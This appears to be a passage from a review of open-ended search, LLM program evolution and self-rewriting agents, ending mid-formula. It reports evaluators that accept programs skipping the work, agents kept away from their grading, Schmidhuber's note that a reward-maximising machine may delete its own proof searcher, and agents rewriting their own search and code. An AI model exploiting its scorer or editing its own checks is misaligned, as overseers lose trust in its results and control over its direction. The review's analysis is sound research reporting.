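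Earlier researchers tried to write formulas for what makes a task interesting, but their searches ended up satisfying the formulas rather than finding interesting tasks. OMNI uses a language model to judge interest, on the grounds that people constantly write about what interests or bores them and the model has learned from this text. The program prompts the model with the tasks the agent already does well and has it pick out which of the others are interesting. It then multiplies the chance of practising each boring task by 0.001.

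In Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, the researchers mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting seven pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 impossible ones. They also tested OMNI on BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, and on AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen where the language model proposed the tasks itself. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counts as learned once the agent succeeds in 20 per cent of attempts, or 60 per cent in the kitchen.

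| Environment | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, the 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

OMNI learned more tasks in total even though it rarely practised the boring ones. But the boring tasks in Crafter were easy to spot, so the experiment shows that a language model can recognise repetition, not that it can recognise a promising new direction. In the kitchen experiment, the other two methods drew on randomly generated tasks that were mostly too hard, so some of OMNI's lead must come from suggesting feasible tasks.

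### Tasks written as code

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) went further by using language models to write the tasks as code. The program picks a task from its archive, finds similar ones, and shows them to a language model, which proposes a new task in plain language. A model then writes the simulated world, the reward, and a separate function that checks for success. Before training begins, a language model judges whether the finished task is interesting compared with its nearest neighbours in the archive. If it is, an agent trains on it, starting from the agent that learned the most similar task. If the agent fails, the program revises the task up to a fixed number of times. If the agent still fails, the program records the task as a failure, which can be used to inform later proposals.

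In one run of 200 iterations, the team skipped the training and assumed that every task was solvable. The run began with three tasks that had no moving objects, and the program went on to generate tasks with moving platforms, levers and rescue-like errands in which the robot fetches objects. The team also did five shorter runs with training. In the one they describe in detail, the agents learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the program rejected one more as uninteresting. For example, the agents learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, and then a bridge with both.

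To measure progress, Faldor's team added to ANNECS the condition that a language model must also rate the task as interesting, given the tasks already solved. The new count kept rising for as long as the team had the resources to run the system, and it rose faster than in versions without the archive or without the interestingness checks. The comparison with the version without interestingness checks is partly circular, because language models both select tasks for being interesting and judge which ones count. The full system also produced a wider spread of tasks, as measured by the similarity of their text and code, and this measure avoids the circularity.

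The bigger change for control is who writes the reward. As *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes, POET's reward still comes from outside the system. POET may generate an unexpected course, but its agents always earn points for walking forward. In OMNI-EPIC, a language model decides what the task is, what earns points and what counts as success. Faldor and colleagues argue that the success check is harder to exploit than the reward because the agent does not train on it. That helps, but the same model writes both, so they can share the same misunderstanding of the task. When 50 people judged whether agents had completed their tasks, they agreed with the success checks 72.7 per cent of the time.

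### Another proxy

Zhang and colleagues, who developed OMNI, acknowledge that a language model's opinion of what is interesting is itself a proxy, and they expect any such model to show flaws once a search optimises against it. If someone trained a task generator to produce tasks that the model rates as interesting, for instance, the ratings might stop being a good guide to what is interesting. They suggest retraining the model on new human ratings as often as necessary, which would involve people in the process again, but they did not test this.

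Later work has mostly checked whether the judge agrees with people. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) compared how people and language models rated mathematics problems. Depending on the model, its average ratings accounted for about 48 to 78 per cent of the variation in average human ratings. Only one model came close to matching how much people differ among themselves. A search guided by the others would therefore tend to miss problems that some people find fascinating and most find dull. *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025) reports high agreement on images, but this is weak evidence, since people and models called nearly all the images interesting.

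A judge can also agree with people for the wrong reason. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) warns that a language model may recognise the reputation of famous results it has read about, which doesn't help it judge a result the search has just produced. The paper's remedy is to train a predictor on the theorems mathematicians had selected by a given date and test it on later selections. This held-out test of interestingness is much fairer than asking about known results, but it still doesn't put the judge under selection pressure, which is what the original objection was about.

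*A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring progress inside the system instead of relying on human taste. The measure is whether the system learns a smaller set of reusable building blocks that combine in more ways. This would remove the judge, but a search could presumably exploit this measure too.

Other recent systems again choose problems by difficulty. In *GenEnv* (2025), one language model generates tasks for another and is rewarded for matching their difficulty to the other's current ability. *SimWorld Studio* (2026) has a coding agent build three-dimensional scenes that change along with the agent training in them, which worked better than training in fixed scenes. Neither rule excludes trivial variants of the right difficulty. *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and Persson, 2026) instead sets up a contest in which language models write environments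 that expose an agent's weaknesses and then write agents to overcome them. Such contests can stall, according to *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025), if one side collapses or both settle into a balance where neither innovates.

### Has any artificial system kept innovating?

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard's evolutionary activity statistics, which are much older than POET, track whether new components keep appearing and whether selection keeps them. In Tierra, a component might be one kind of program. It gains one unit of activity per copy at each time step, so ten copies that last 50 steps gain 500. Researchers estimate how much of that is luck by running a "neutral shadow", a version of the system in which selection is random. If a typical component gains 200 in the shadow, the remaining 300 suggests that the Tierra program survived because it was useful.

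This gives three quantities: the number of different components, their average accumulated activity, and the rate at which new components pass a threshold of activity. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) explains that a system counts as unbounded if new components never stop passing the threshold and at least one of the other two quantities keeps growing. According to *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, Tierra fails this test, and so does Echo, another well-known artificial world. Geb passes despite its limitations.

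The statistics do not show whether new components build on earlier ones, so a system could score well by replacing one simple thing with another. A newer set of measures, MODES, also covers complexity and other features, but *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) argues that some of these measures only make sense in Avida. Proposed requirements may also be too easy to meet. Taylor's *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* discusses a 2019 paper in which Hintze presented a simple evolving program and claimed that it met every requirement that had been proposed.

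Most artificial evolutionary systems eventually stop becoming more complex, as *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) notes. Enhanced POET and OMNI-EPIC had not stalled by their own measures when their runs ended, but a finite run cannot show that a system would continue forever. For example, the original POET's count of new courses at first rose about as fast as Enhanced POET's, and someone who stopped both after 15,000 iterations would have had little reason to expect that the original was about to run out of new courses.

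## Language models as the source of variation

The language models in OMNI-EPIC wrote tasks. In a larger family of systems, people set the task and language models write the solutions, nearly always as programs. These are directed searches because each optimises one stated score, but they use archives and grids developed for open-ended search.

### Edits instead of random mutations

Random changes to the text of a program mostly break it. Suppose a program that arranges 26 circles contains the line `for i in range(26):`. Changing one character at random usually produces a line that won't run. If it does run, for example with 36 in place of 26, the result is seldom better. Earlier searches mostly avoided this problem by mutating numbers, such as the settings of a neural network, which still runs with almost any values.

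A language model can change a program's square grid of circles to a hexagonal one and update every later line that depends on the grid. Its prompt contains the parent program, that program's score, a description of the task and an instruction to write something better. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* that variation is then no longer blind, because the model already favours programs it predicts will score well. Some selection therefore happens before the evaluator runs.

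Programs written by a model can still fail, especially when the model has no working parent program to start from. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) had gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 8,000 programs from scratch for planning data transfers between cloud providers. About 38 per cent returned an error instead of a score.

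### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

The approach became widely known through FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that appeared in *Nature* in 2024. A language model wrote new versions of a single function, and an evaluator scored them automatically. FunSearch found new constructions in combinatorics, including for the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points one can choose from a many-dimensional grid without any three lying in a line. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) reports that searches of this kind typically needed thousands of evaluations.

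Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) extended the method from single functions to whole codebases. It beat the best known result on 20 per cent of more than 50 open mathematical problems and matched it on roughly 75 per cent. For example, it arranged 593 non-overlapping spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions, more than anyone had managed before. It also found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, improving on a method from 1969.

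Google also applied AlphaEvolve to its own computing. One result shortened the training of its Gemini models by 1 per cent. Because Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's edits, the search has slightly sped up the training of its own source of variation. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists later uses in other fields. In one, AlphaEvolve increased how often a neural network found a workable solution to a problem in running electricity grids, from 14 to more than 88 per cent of cases.

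### One cycle of the search

AlphaEvolve's code is not public, but ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from the company Sakana AI, works in much the same way. A standard test for both is to pack 26 circles into a square so that none overlap and the sum of their radii is as large as possible.

A cycle begins when the system picks a parent from its database of earlier programs. One of ShinkaEvolve's rules ranks the programs by score and gives the program at rank r a chance of being picked proportional to 1/r^α. The exponent α sets the selection pressure. With three programs and α = 1, the chances are 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. With α = 0, all three are equally likely, and with a very large α the system nearly always picks the best program.

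Another rule also favours programs that the search has used less often. It gives each program the weight s/(1 + N), where N is its number of offspring and s is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with its score and equals 0.5 at the median. A median program without offspring has a weight of 0.5, while the best program has a weight of at most 0.1 once it has nine offspring, so the search then picks the median program at least five times as often.

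The system builds a prompt from the parent's code, its scores and any written feedback, and adds a few other programs as inspiration. A language model replaces some lines, rewrites the whole program or combines two programs. Markers in the code identify the parts that must stay the same, and ShinkaEvolve rejects any edit that changes them. The evaluator then runs the new program, checks that the circles fit, and adds up the radii. The system stores the program with its score and feedback.

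Most of these systems divide the database into islands, which are separate populations that exchange programs only occasionally. Islands are meant to prevent premature convergence, because a program that takes over one island needs time to spread to the others. *RankEvolve* (2026) gives each island its own MAP-Elites grid, with code length and difference from other programs as descriptors. At regular intervals, the best programs on each island move to neighbouring islands. In *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), the default is five islands holding up to 25 programs in total, with migration every 25 iterations.

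### Cheap tests before costly ones

Running a program often takes longer than writing it. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), one version of AlphaEvolve allowed up to 1,000 seconds for a single evaluation. Staged evaluation saves much of this time by giving every candidate a quick test first and running the full test only on those that pass.

Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates, the full test takes 1,000 seconds per candidate, and a one-second check rejects 60 per cent of the candidates. Running the full test on every candidate would take 1,000,000 seconds, or more than 11 days on one machine. Running the check first reduces the total to 1,000 + 400 × 1,000 = 401,000 seconds, or less than five days.

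*LoongFlow* (Wan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses a stage of this kind to catch errors such as typing mistakes and missing imports, which the language model can then correct. ShinkaEvolve compares new code with existing programs before running it, to avoid testing near-copies. A quick test is safest when it rejects only programs that would certainly fail. If it instead scores candidates on a small version of the problem, it may discard a program that does well only on large versions.

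### Handing the search to an agent

In AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, fixed rules decide which earlier programs the language model sees, and the model only writes the next one. ShinkaEvolve does adapt a little as it runs, by shifting work towards whichever language models have produced the largest improvements and periodically summarising what has worked. It beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing with only 150 samples, although its standard prompt included the best known result and expert hints. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) reproduced ShinkaEvolve's result in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three without the hints.

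Three systems from 2026 give more of the search to a coding agent, a language model that works through many steps and can use tools.

| System | What the model or agent decides | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | the content of each edit | parent selection, archive rules, evaluator |
| CORAL | also which attempts to read, when to test or submit, what to record | evaluator, default reminders to reflect or change direction |
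| AgentDiscover | also which selection rule to follow, if any, and when to restart with an empty context | evaluator, database tools, budget |
| Organon | also the code of its selection rules, memory and tools | evaluator, number of candidates |

*CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared a single CORAL agent with ShinkaEvolve, OpenEvolve (an open-source version of AlphaEvolve) and EvoX, which also evolves its selection rules. CORAL ran for no longer than the shortest of the other runs. It matched or beat all three systems on 11 mathematical and systems tasks, and submitted between 3 and 56 candidates per task, while the others usually needed more. However, the submission count makes CORAL look more efficient than it was, because it leaves out programs the agent tested privately before submitting. On a database transaction scheduling task, the agent ran such tests for 61 per cent of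 its attempts.

*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) makes some of its comparisons at equal spending on the language model, which is fairer. One task was to make a program run in as few steps, or cycles, as possible on a simulated processor. With $25, AgentDiscover reached 1,016 cycles, compared with 1,225 for the best of the other systems. With $100, it reached 960, compared with 1,098 for EvoX and 1,148 for CORAL. It also had the highest score in five past programming contests at equal spending. Most of these figures come from single runs, but AgentDiscover had the best average on all nine tasks where the team repeated runs.

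Organon's agent can rewrite its search procedure, which makes it similar to the self-modifying agents in the next section. In *Organon*, Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared it with three other systems, allowing each 100 candidates per task. Over ten programming-contest tasks, it scored on average 20.5 per cent higher than EvoX on test cases that the search had not used. It did worse than EvoX on two geometric problems, one of them circle packing, and on one of four tasks in speeding up code for graphics processors.

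In one run, Organon's agent installed a reversed survival rule that kept the five weakest candidates. The agent later noticed the error, corrected it and revived a discarded candidate that became an ancestor of the final winner. An agent that can change its own search can also damage it, and in this case the repair depended on a record of discarded candidates.

Organon's agent also uses computation to analyse and revise its search, so equal numbers of candidates do not mean equal computation. Ahmed and colleagues have not yet run controlled tests to separate the effect of each revision. AgentDiscover's results are therefore better evidence than Organon's that an agent can improve on fixed rules for the same money.

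### What makes a model a good optimiser

Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran 15 language models through the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks, such as planning routes, improving prompts and finding equations. They ran each model twice on each task, with 30 generations of ten offspring per run, which produced 72,000 candidates in total. Models that did better at a task without any search tended to finish with better results, but this explained only part of the difference. Some models with nearly identical starting ability finished with very different results.

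The successful models made many small improvements and gradually concentrated on one region of possible solutions. Weaker models jumped between distant regions, occasionally making a large gain and then stagnating. How often a model beat the previous best score explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as its ability without search did. The average novelty of its candidates explained almost none, although novelty did make an improvement more likely when the search stayed close to solutions that already scored well.

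These findings partly follow from the design of the study. A run that often improves on its best score tends to finish with a high one. The loop also chose parents only from the top fifth of the population, so a novel but mediocre program had little chance to lead to a good one. Novelty search succeeded in the hard maze by keeping such candidates. The models tested were also old by late 2026, with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the strongest.

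### Whether the evolutionary machinery still matters

A strong model might write a good program from the task description without using parents, islands or grids. Gideoni and colleagues tested this on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, spending $20 per method on each problem. Sampling programs independently and keeping the best one matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. Showing the model random earlier programs that had run successfully, whatever their scores, matched or beat it on six. The team could only afford one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the exact counts are uncertain.

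Reformulating the problem made a bigger difference than the choice of search method. On one problem, every method improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 (lower is better). When the researchers reformulated the problem by hand, every method reached 0.3482. Gideoni and colleagues conclude that these systems are open-ended only in a confined sense, because people still choose the space the systems search.

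Oved and colleagues found that comparisons between evolution and independent sampling often favour evolution by counting candidates instead of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. An evolutionary candidate uses about six times as many tokens as an independent one, because its prompt includes earlier programs. They compared the two approaches using the same number of tokens for each, with three evolutionary systems on five tasks, and excluded programs that had exploited the scorer. Evolution's advantage was 5 per cent or less in 12 of the 15 comparisons. It was 23 to 28 per cent in the other three, which were all on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Independent sampling had almost stopped improving by the end, while evolution was still improving, so longer runs would probably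 favour evolution more.

Many published rankings also rest on one run per system. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran the same three systems 40 times each on every task. On the cloud-transfer task, EvoX ranked last by expected score from a single run, but first by best score from 40 runs.

*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 search recipes for building on earlier programs with a baseline that always edited the best program so far. The tests used four language models on three mathematical problems and produced more than 3.1 million model outputs. No recipe was reliably better than the baseline. The strongest edited a randomly chosen earlier program 20 per cent of the time, but its lead was not statistically significant after correction for the number of recipes tested. The full OpenEvolve recipe,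 with islands and a MAP-Elites grid, ranked last.

On the other side, *CodeEvolve* (2025) removed components from its own system and found that the system needed MAP-Elites to surpass AlphaEvolve's results. Migration between islands was also important, though too much reduced diversity. Qu and colleagues showed that the notes CORAL's agent keeps are also useful. Without notes or reusable tools, the agent's best result on the processor task worsened from 1,350 cycles to 1,601.

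These results suggest that building on earlier programs helps most when a good program can be improved many times, as on the Heilbronn problem. Methods for preserving diversity help in some settings and waste effort in others. Gupta and colleagues used fairly small models, so their result is weak evidence about the strongest ones. AgentDiscover gives a hint about much stronger models, since it ran on Claude Opus 5 in many tests and let the agent choose the search rule. In three of the eight sessions its developers examined, the agent queried the database for the best candidate for each idea, which is the MAP-Elites rule.

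### When one model makes every edit

A single model tends to produce similar ideas repeatedly, which can narrow a search even when the selection rule is lenient. Islands do not fully solve this, because using the same model to edit the programs on every island can lead to similar solutions even without migration. Developers have therefore tried to vary the edits as well as protect the population's diversity.

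AlphaEvolve uses a fast model to generate many ideas and a stronger one for more careful suggestions, while ShinkaEvolve draws on models from several companies. There is little evidence yet that mixing models helps. Gideoni and colleagues saw no clear gain in cost-efficiency from ShinkaEvolve's occasional use of cheaper models. Organon's agent tried another model on one contest task and stopped after ten candidates brought no improvement.

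ShinkaEvolve also filters out repetitive programs. It converts each program into a list of numbers and compares these lists. If a new program is too similar to an existing one, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful. This saves evaluations, but relying on a model to judge novelty has the same weaknesses as in OMNI.

Wan and colleagues instead lower the selection pressure when the population becomes too uniform. LoongFlow selects a program with score R as a parent with probability proportional to e^(R/τ), where τ, the temperature, rises as diversity falls. With two programs scoring 1 and 2, the better one is selected about 73 per cent of the time at τ = 1, but only 55 per cent at τ = 5. Raising the temperature gives other lineages a better chance, though it can't supply ideas that the model never proposes.

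Another problem is that a long-running agent's earlier reasoning shapes what it tries next. AgentDiscover ends such a session and starts a new one with an empty context but the same database. After more than five candidates without progress, restarting raised both the chance of an improvement and its average size. CORAL runs several agents with separate histories. On the processor task, four agents using the same model had an average overlap of 0.43 in the strategies they described, where 1 means identical, so sharing a model had not made them all search in the same way.

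Running more agents also costs more. CORAL's four agents got down to 1,103 cycles, compared with 1,350 for one agent, but used 596 evaluations instead of 56. They also beat the best of four agents working separately, so sharing discoveries helped. On transaction scheduling, Farahbakhsh and colleagues saw no clear difference between four agents and one at equal spending.

### The need for an automatic evaluator

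All these systems need a program that can score each candidate without a person. Farahbakhsh and colleagues name this as a limit of AgentDiscover, and Google DeepMind likewise restricts AlphaEvolve to problems whose solutions a computer can verify. A computer can quickly check whether circles overlap, but it has no comparable test for whether a housing policy is fair. A language model could rate the policy, but its rating would be another proxy.

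Even on technical problems, the evaluator may miss part of the task. Three of the five scorers that Oved and colleagues examined accepted programs that skipped most of the work. As agents take over more of the search, people's control over its direction depends more on the evaluator. CORAL hides the details of the grading from its agents, AgentDiscover scores candidates outside the agent's workspace, and Organon lets its agent rewrite almost everything except the official evaluator and the budget.

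## Agents that rewrite their own code

Organon's agent can revise how it searches for better programs. A self-modifying agent goes further and tries to improve its own program. If a better agent is also better at improving agents, each round of changes could make the next more productive. The mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case in 1965. He thought a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind, as Salvaggio (2026) recounts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

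### Rewriting only after a proof

The Gödel machine is the theoretical ideal of a self-rewriting agent. Schmidhuber (2003) describes it in *Gödel Machines* as a program that may change any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change is worth making.

The machine starts with two routines. One works on the task, using any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, its surroundings and a utility function, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. This second routine generates pairs, each consisting of a candidate rewrite and an attempted proof, until it proves that

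u(make this rewrite now) > u(leave the code as it is)

where u is the expected utility. The machine then carries out the rewrite, which may replace even the proof searcher.

This test is demanding because the right-hand side, the value of leaving the code as it is, includes any better rewrite the machine might find by continuing to search. A proof therefore shows that making this change now is better than waiting for another one. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine can't get stuck on a change that is merely better than nothing, provided its axioms are consistent.

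If a machine rewrites its code only after proving that the change is worthwhile, some of the proofs would be easy. For example, doubling the speed of one of its proof searcher's subroutines is clearly worth a short interruption if the machine will run for a long time. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to pass up some good changes even with unlimited computing time. With limited time, it also has to pass up changes whose proofs take too long to find.

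Nobody has axioms from which to prove how a language model will respond to a new tool, so present-day agents cannot prove in advance that adding one will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool for running tests to a coding agent. Whether the tool helps depends on the task and on how the agent's language model was trained, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another.

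Even a proof wouldn't guarantee that the machine does what its designers want, because it shows only that a rewrite is right according to the utility function. Schmidhuber notes that if repeating one action as fast as possible brings the most reward, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

### Testing instead of proving

Researchers have long built self-modifying programs that rely on evidence of whether their changes work. EURISKO, from the 1980s, rewrote its own rules of thumb, but Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that it depended heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove bad rules. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and colleagues developed the success-story algorithm, which undid self-modifications that had not increased the rate at which the program earned reward.

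The Darwin Gödel Machine uses coding tests as its evidence. Each of its agents consists of a language model with frozen weights and the Python code around it, called the scaffold, which contains the prompts, the tools and the order in which the agent does things. The agents rewrite only the scaffold. A run begins with one simple agent that has a tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. Each iteration then has four steps:

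1. The program picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of being picked rises roughly in proportion to its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test attempts and proposes one feature to add.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The program tests the child. If the child still runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

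The program evaluates each child in stages. On SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, every child first attempts 10 tasks, and those that show they can edit code attempt 50 more. A child that solves over 40 per cent of these 60 tasks and ranks among the two best in the archive then attempts another 140, for a total of 200.

The design assumes that an agent that is good at coding tests is also good at improving itself. This is plausible because an agent that edits its own scaffold is doing a coding task. But the design then uses the same score both to measure how good the agent is now and to predict how good its descendants will be.

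### What 80 iterations achieved

The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made all the self-modifications and attempted the SWE-bench tasks, while OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the Polyglot tasks. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues then gave the best agents other language models and tested each agent on the benchmark it had not evolved on.

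| Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini instead | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Full Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Full Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

The gains carried over to other language models, so the agent had not just adapted to the quirks of one. The changes were ones a human engineer might make. The evolved agent could view part of a file instead of the whole, replace a single passage of text, and make several attempts at a task and have a language model pick the best. But transfer between benchmarks was uneven, and the agent evolved on Polyglot improved only slightly on SWE-bench.

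On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent, a gain of 24 points. On the full benchmark the gain was 16.5 points, so nearly a third of the apparent improvement was specific to those 50 tasks.

Two further experiments each removed one part of the system. In the first, the original agent made every modification, so the agent doing the editing never improved. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. In the second, the system kept no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so one bad change made later improvements harder to reach. The full system did better than both reduced versions on both benchmarks. The archive also mattered to the best agent's lineage, which twice passed through an agent that scored lower than its parent.

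These scores no longer show how well agents can code. A later starting agent with GPT-5 mini solved 53.2 per cent of the full SWE-bench Verified set before any self-modification, a higher score than the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent had reached on its subset after two weeks. Researchers also worry that language models have seen SWE-bench problems in training. Comparisons between the scores are still useful evidence about self-modification.

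### Judging agents by their descendants

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption that a high-scoring agent makes a good ancestor, and found that an agent's own score is a weak guide to what its descendants will achieve. They examined the family trees produced by the Darwin Gödel Machine and by SICA, a similar system from *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025). For each agent, they compared the score that guided the search with the best score among its descendants. On a 60-task part of SWE-bench, the correlation between the two scores was 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.444 for SICA. On Polyglot, the correlations were 0.383 and 0.274.

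The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead scores an agent by its clade, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The score is the number of tests the clade's agents have passed divided by the number they have attempted.

Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its two children pass 4 and 2. Together, A and its children form a clade that has passed 12 of 30, or 40 per cent. Agent B passes 4 of 10, but its two children pass 6 and 8, so its clade has passed 18 of 30, or 60 per cent. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A as the next parent, because both agents have two children and A has the higher score. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B, because B's clade has the higher pass rate.

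It also allows for uncertainty by drawing a random value for each clade from the range its results make plausible, then breeding from the agent whose clade has the highest value. A clade with few tests has a wide range, so it still has a chance of being chosen. The earlier systems gave each new agent a whole batch of tests straight away, but this one decides after every test whether to test an existing agent again or create a new one, so an agent that keeps failing gets few tests.

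The clade measure correlated with the descendants' success at 0.778 on SWE-bench and 0.626 on Polyglot. Both figures are weighted towards agents with more tests. When every agent counts equally, the SWE-bench correlation falls to 0.512, which narrows the lead over SICA (0.444).

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA each had 800 test attempts and started from the same agent, which solved 40 per cent of the 60 SWE-bench tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7 per cent, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3 and SICA 50.0. The first two differ by only two tasks, which could easily be luck. The difference in computing time is more convincing, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231.

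In a longer run of 8,000 attempts on the full benchmark, the agent's score rose from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, its score rose from 34.8 to 40.1 per cent. A leading human-designed agent with the same language model scored 39.6 per cent on those tasks.

Wang and colleagues also prove that anyone who knew the true long-run value of every clade could make the same decisions about rewrites as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's test performance matters, that tests are repeatable, and that finding proofs uses no resources. Because the Huxley-Gödel Machine has to estimate a clade's value from past tests, the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

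### Making the improver editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents rewrite their own code, but they follow a fixed, hand-written procedure to turn test logs into an instruction for the next change. The system was designed for coding, and its central assumption is that an agent that gets better at its task also gets better at modifying itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that this assumption fails in other domains, since an agent that learned to write better poetry would not thereby get better at editing its own code.

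A hyperagent is a single editable program that contains a task agent, which does the task, and a meta agent, which modifies the program, including itself. The hyperagent can therefore change how it looks for improvements as well as how it does the task. The rules for choosing parents and scoring results stay fixed in the main experiments.

Hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot, without a procedure written for coding. The researchers then ran them on two other tasks together: predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper, and designing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot. The hyperagents' median accuracy on test papers over five runs was 0.710, compared with 0.0 for the original Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.590 for a version the researchers had adapted to these tasks by hand. The difference between the hyperagents and the adapted version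 was not statistically significant.

During the search, the agents designed rewards for making the robot walk. In the final test, the evolved agents had to design a reward that would raise the robot's body as high as possible. The hyperagents nearly always designed rewards that made it jump, while the hand-adapted system's rewards often only made it stand tall.

The team used a measure called imp@50 to test whether hyperagents had become better at improving things in general. A meta agent, kept frozen throughout, produces 50 new task agents from a starting task agent and its descendants. The best of these, chosen on separate validation tasks, takes a final test, and imp@50 is its score minus the starting agent's score. If the starting agent scored 0.2 and the best new agent scored 0.5, imp@50 would be 0.3.

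The researchers took meta agents and task agents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards and used them on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems.

| Transferred from earlier runs | Median imp@50 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Hyperagents' task agents only | 0.100 |
| Hyperagents' meta agents only | 0.620 |
| Both parts of the hyperagents | 0.630 |
| Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 |

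Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agents. In earlier runs they had developed practices that are useful for any task, such as recording which changes helped and why others failed. This is good evidence that a procedure for making improvements can itself improve and transfer to a new field.

The gain is less impressive than it looks, because the measure counts the effect of a formatting fix as new ability. The starting agent scored 0.0 because its answers were not in the required format, not because its language model was unable to grade mathematics. Once a meta agent fixed the format, the score would have jumped to the level the model could already reach.

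A longer experiment tested whether the advantage lasted. Over 200 iterations in which the meta agents could keep changing, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.610. The earlier experience had sped up the start of the search, but the final difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues say that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

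### Eight days against two years

According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a more recent system, AIDE² from the company Weco AI, spent eight days rewriting its research agent without human help, and the result beat a version experts had tuned by hand for two years. In July 2026, Weco published this as the first experimental evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which a system gets better at improving itself.

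The comparison of eight days with two years is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that runs around the clock can test far more versions in a day than an engineer can. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), a Chinese review of the field, describes AIDE² as one agent rewriting the code of another. Improving the second agent does not by itself make the first one better at rewriting. According to the review, Weco claims only the lowest of three levels of self-improvement and regards the other two as unproven. AIDE² therefore shows that automated search can beat expert tuning, but not that its gains build on one another.

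### Does self-improvement compound?

A system can improve itself many times without running away. What matters is how the gain from one round compares with the gain from the round before. In a simple model, the first round gains g points and each later round gains r times as much as the last. After n rounds, the total gain is

g + gr + gr² + … + grⁿ⁻¹ = g(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r), for r ≠ 1.

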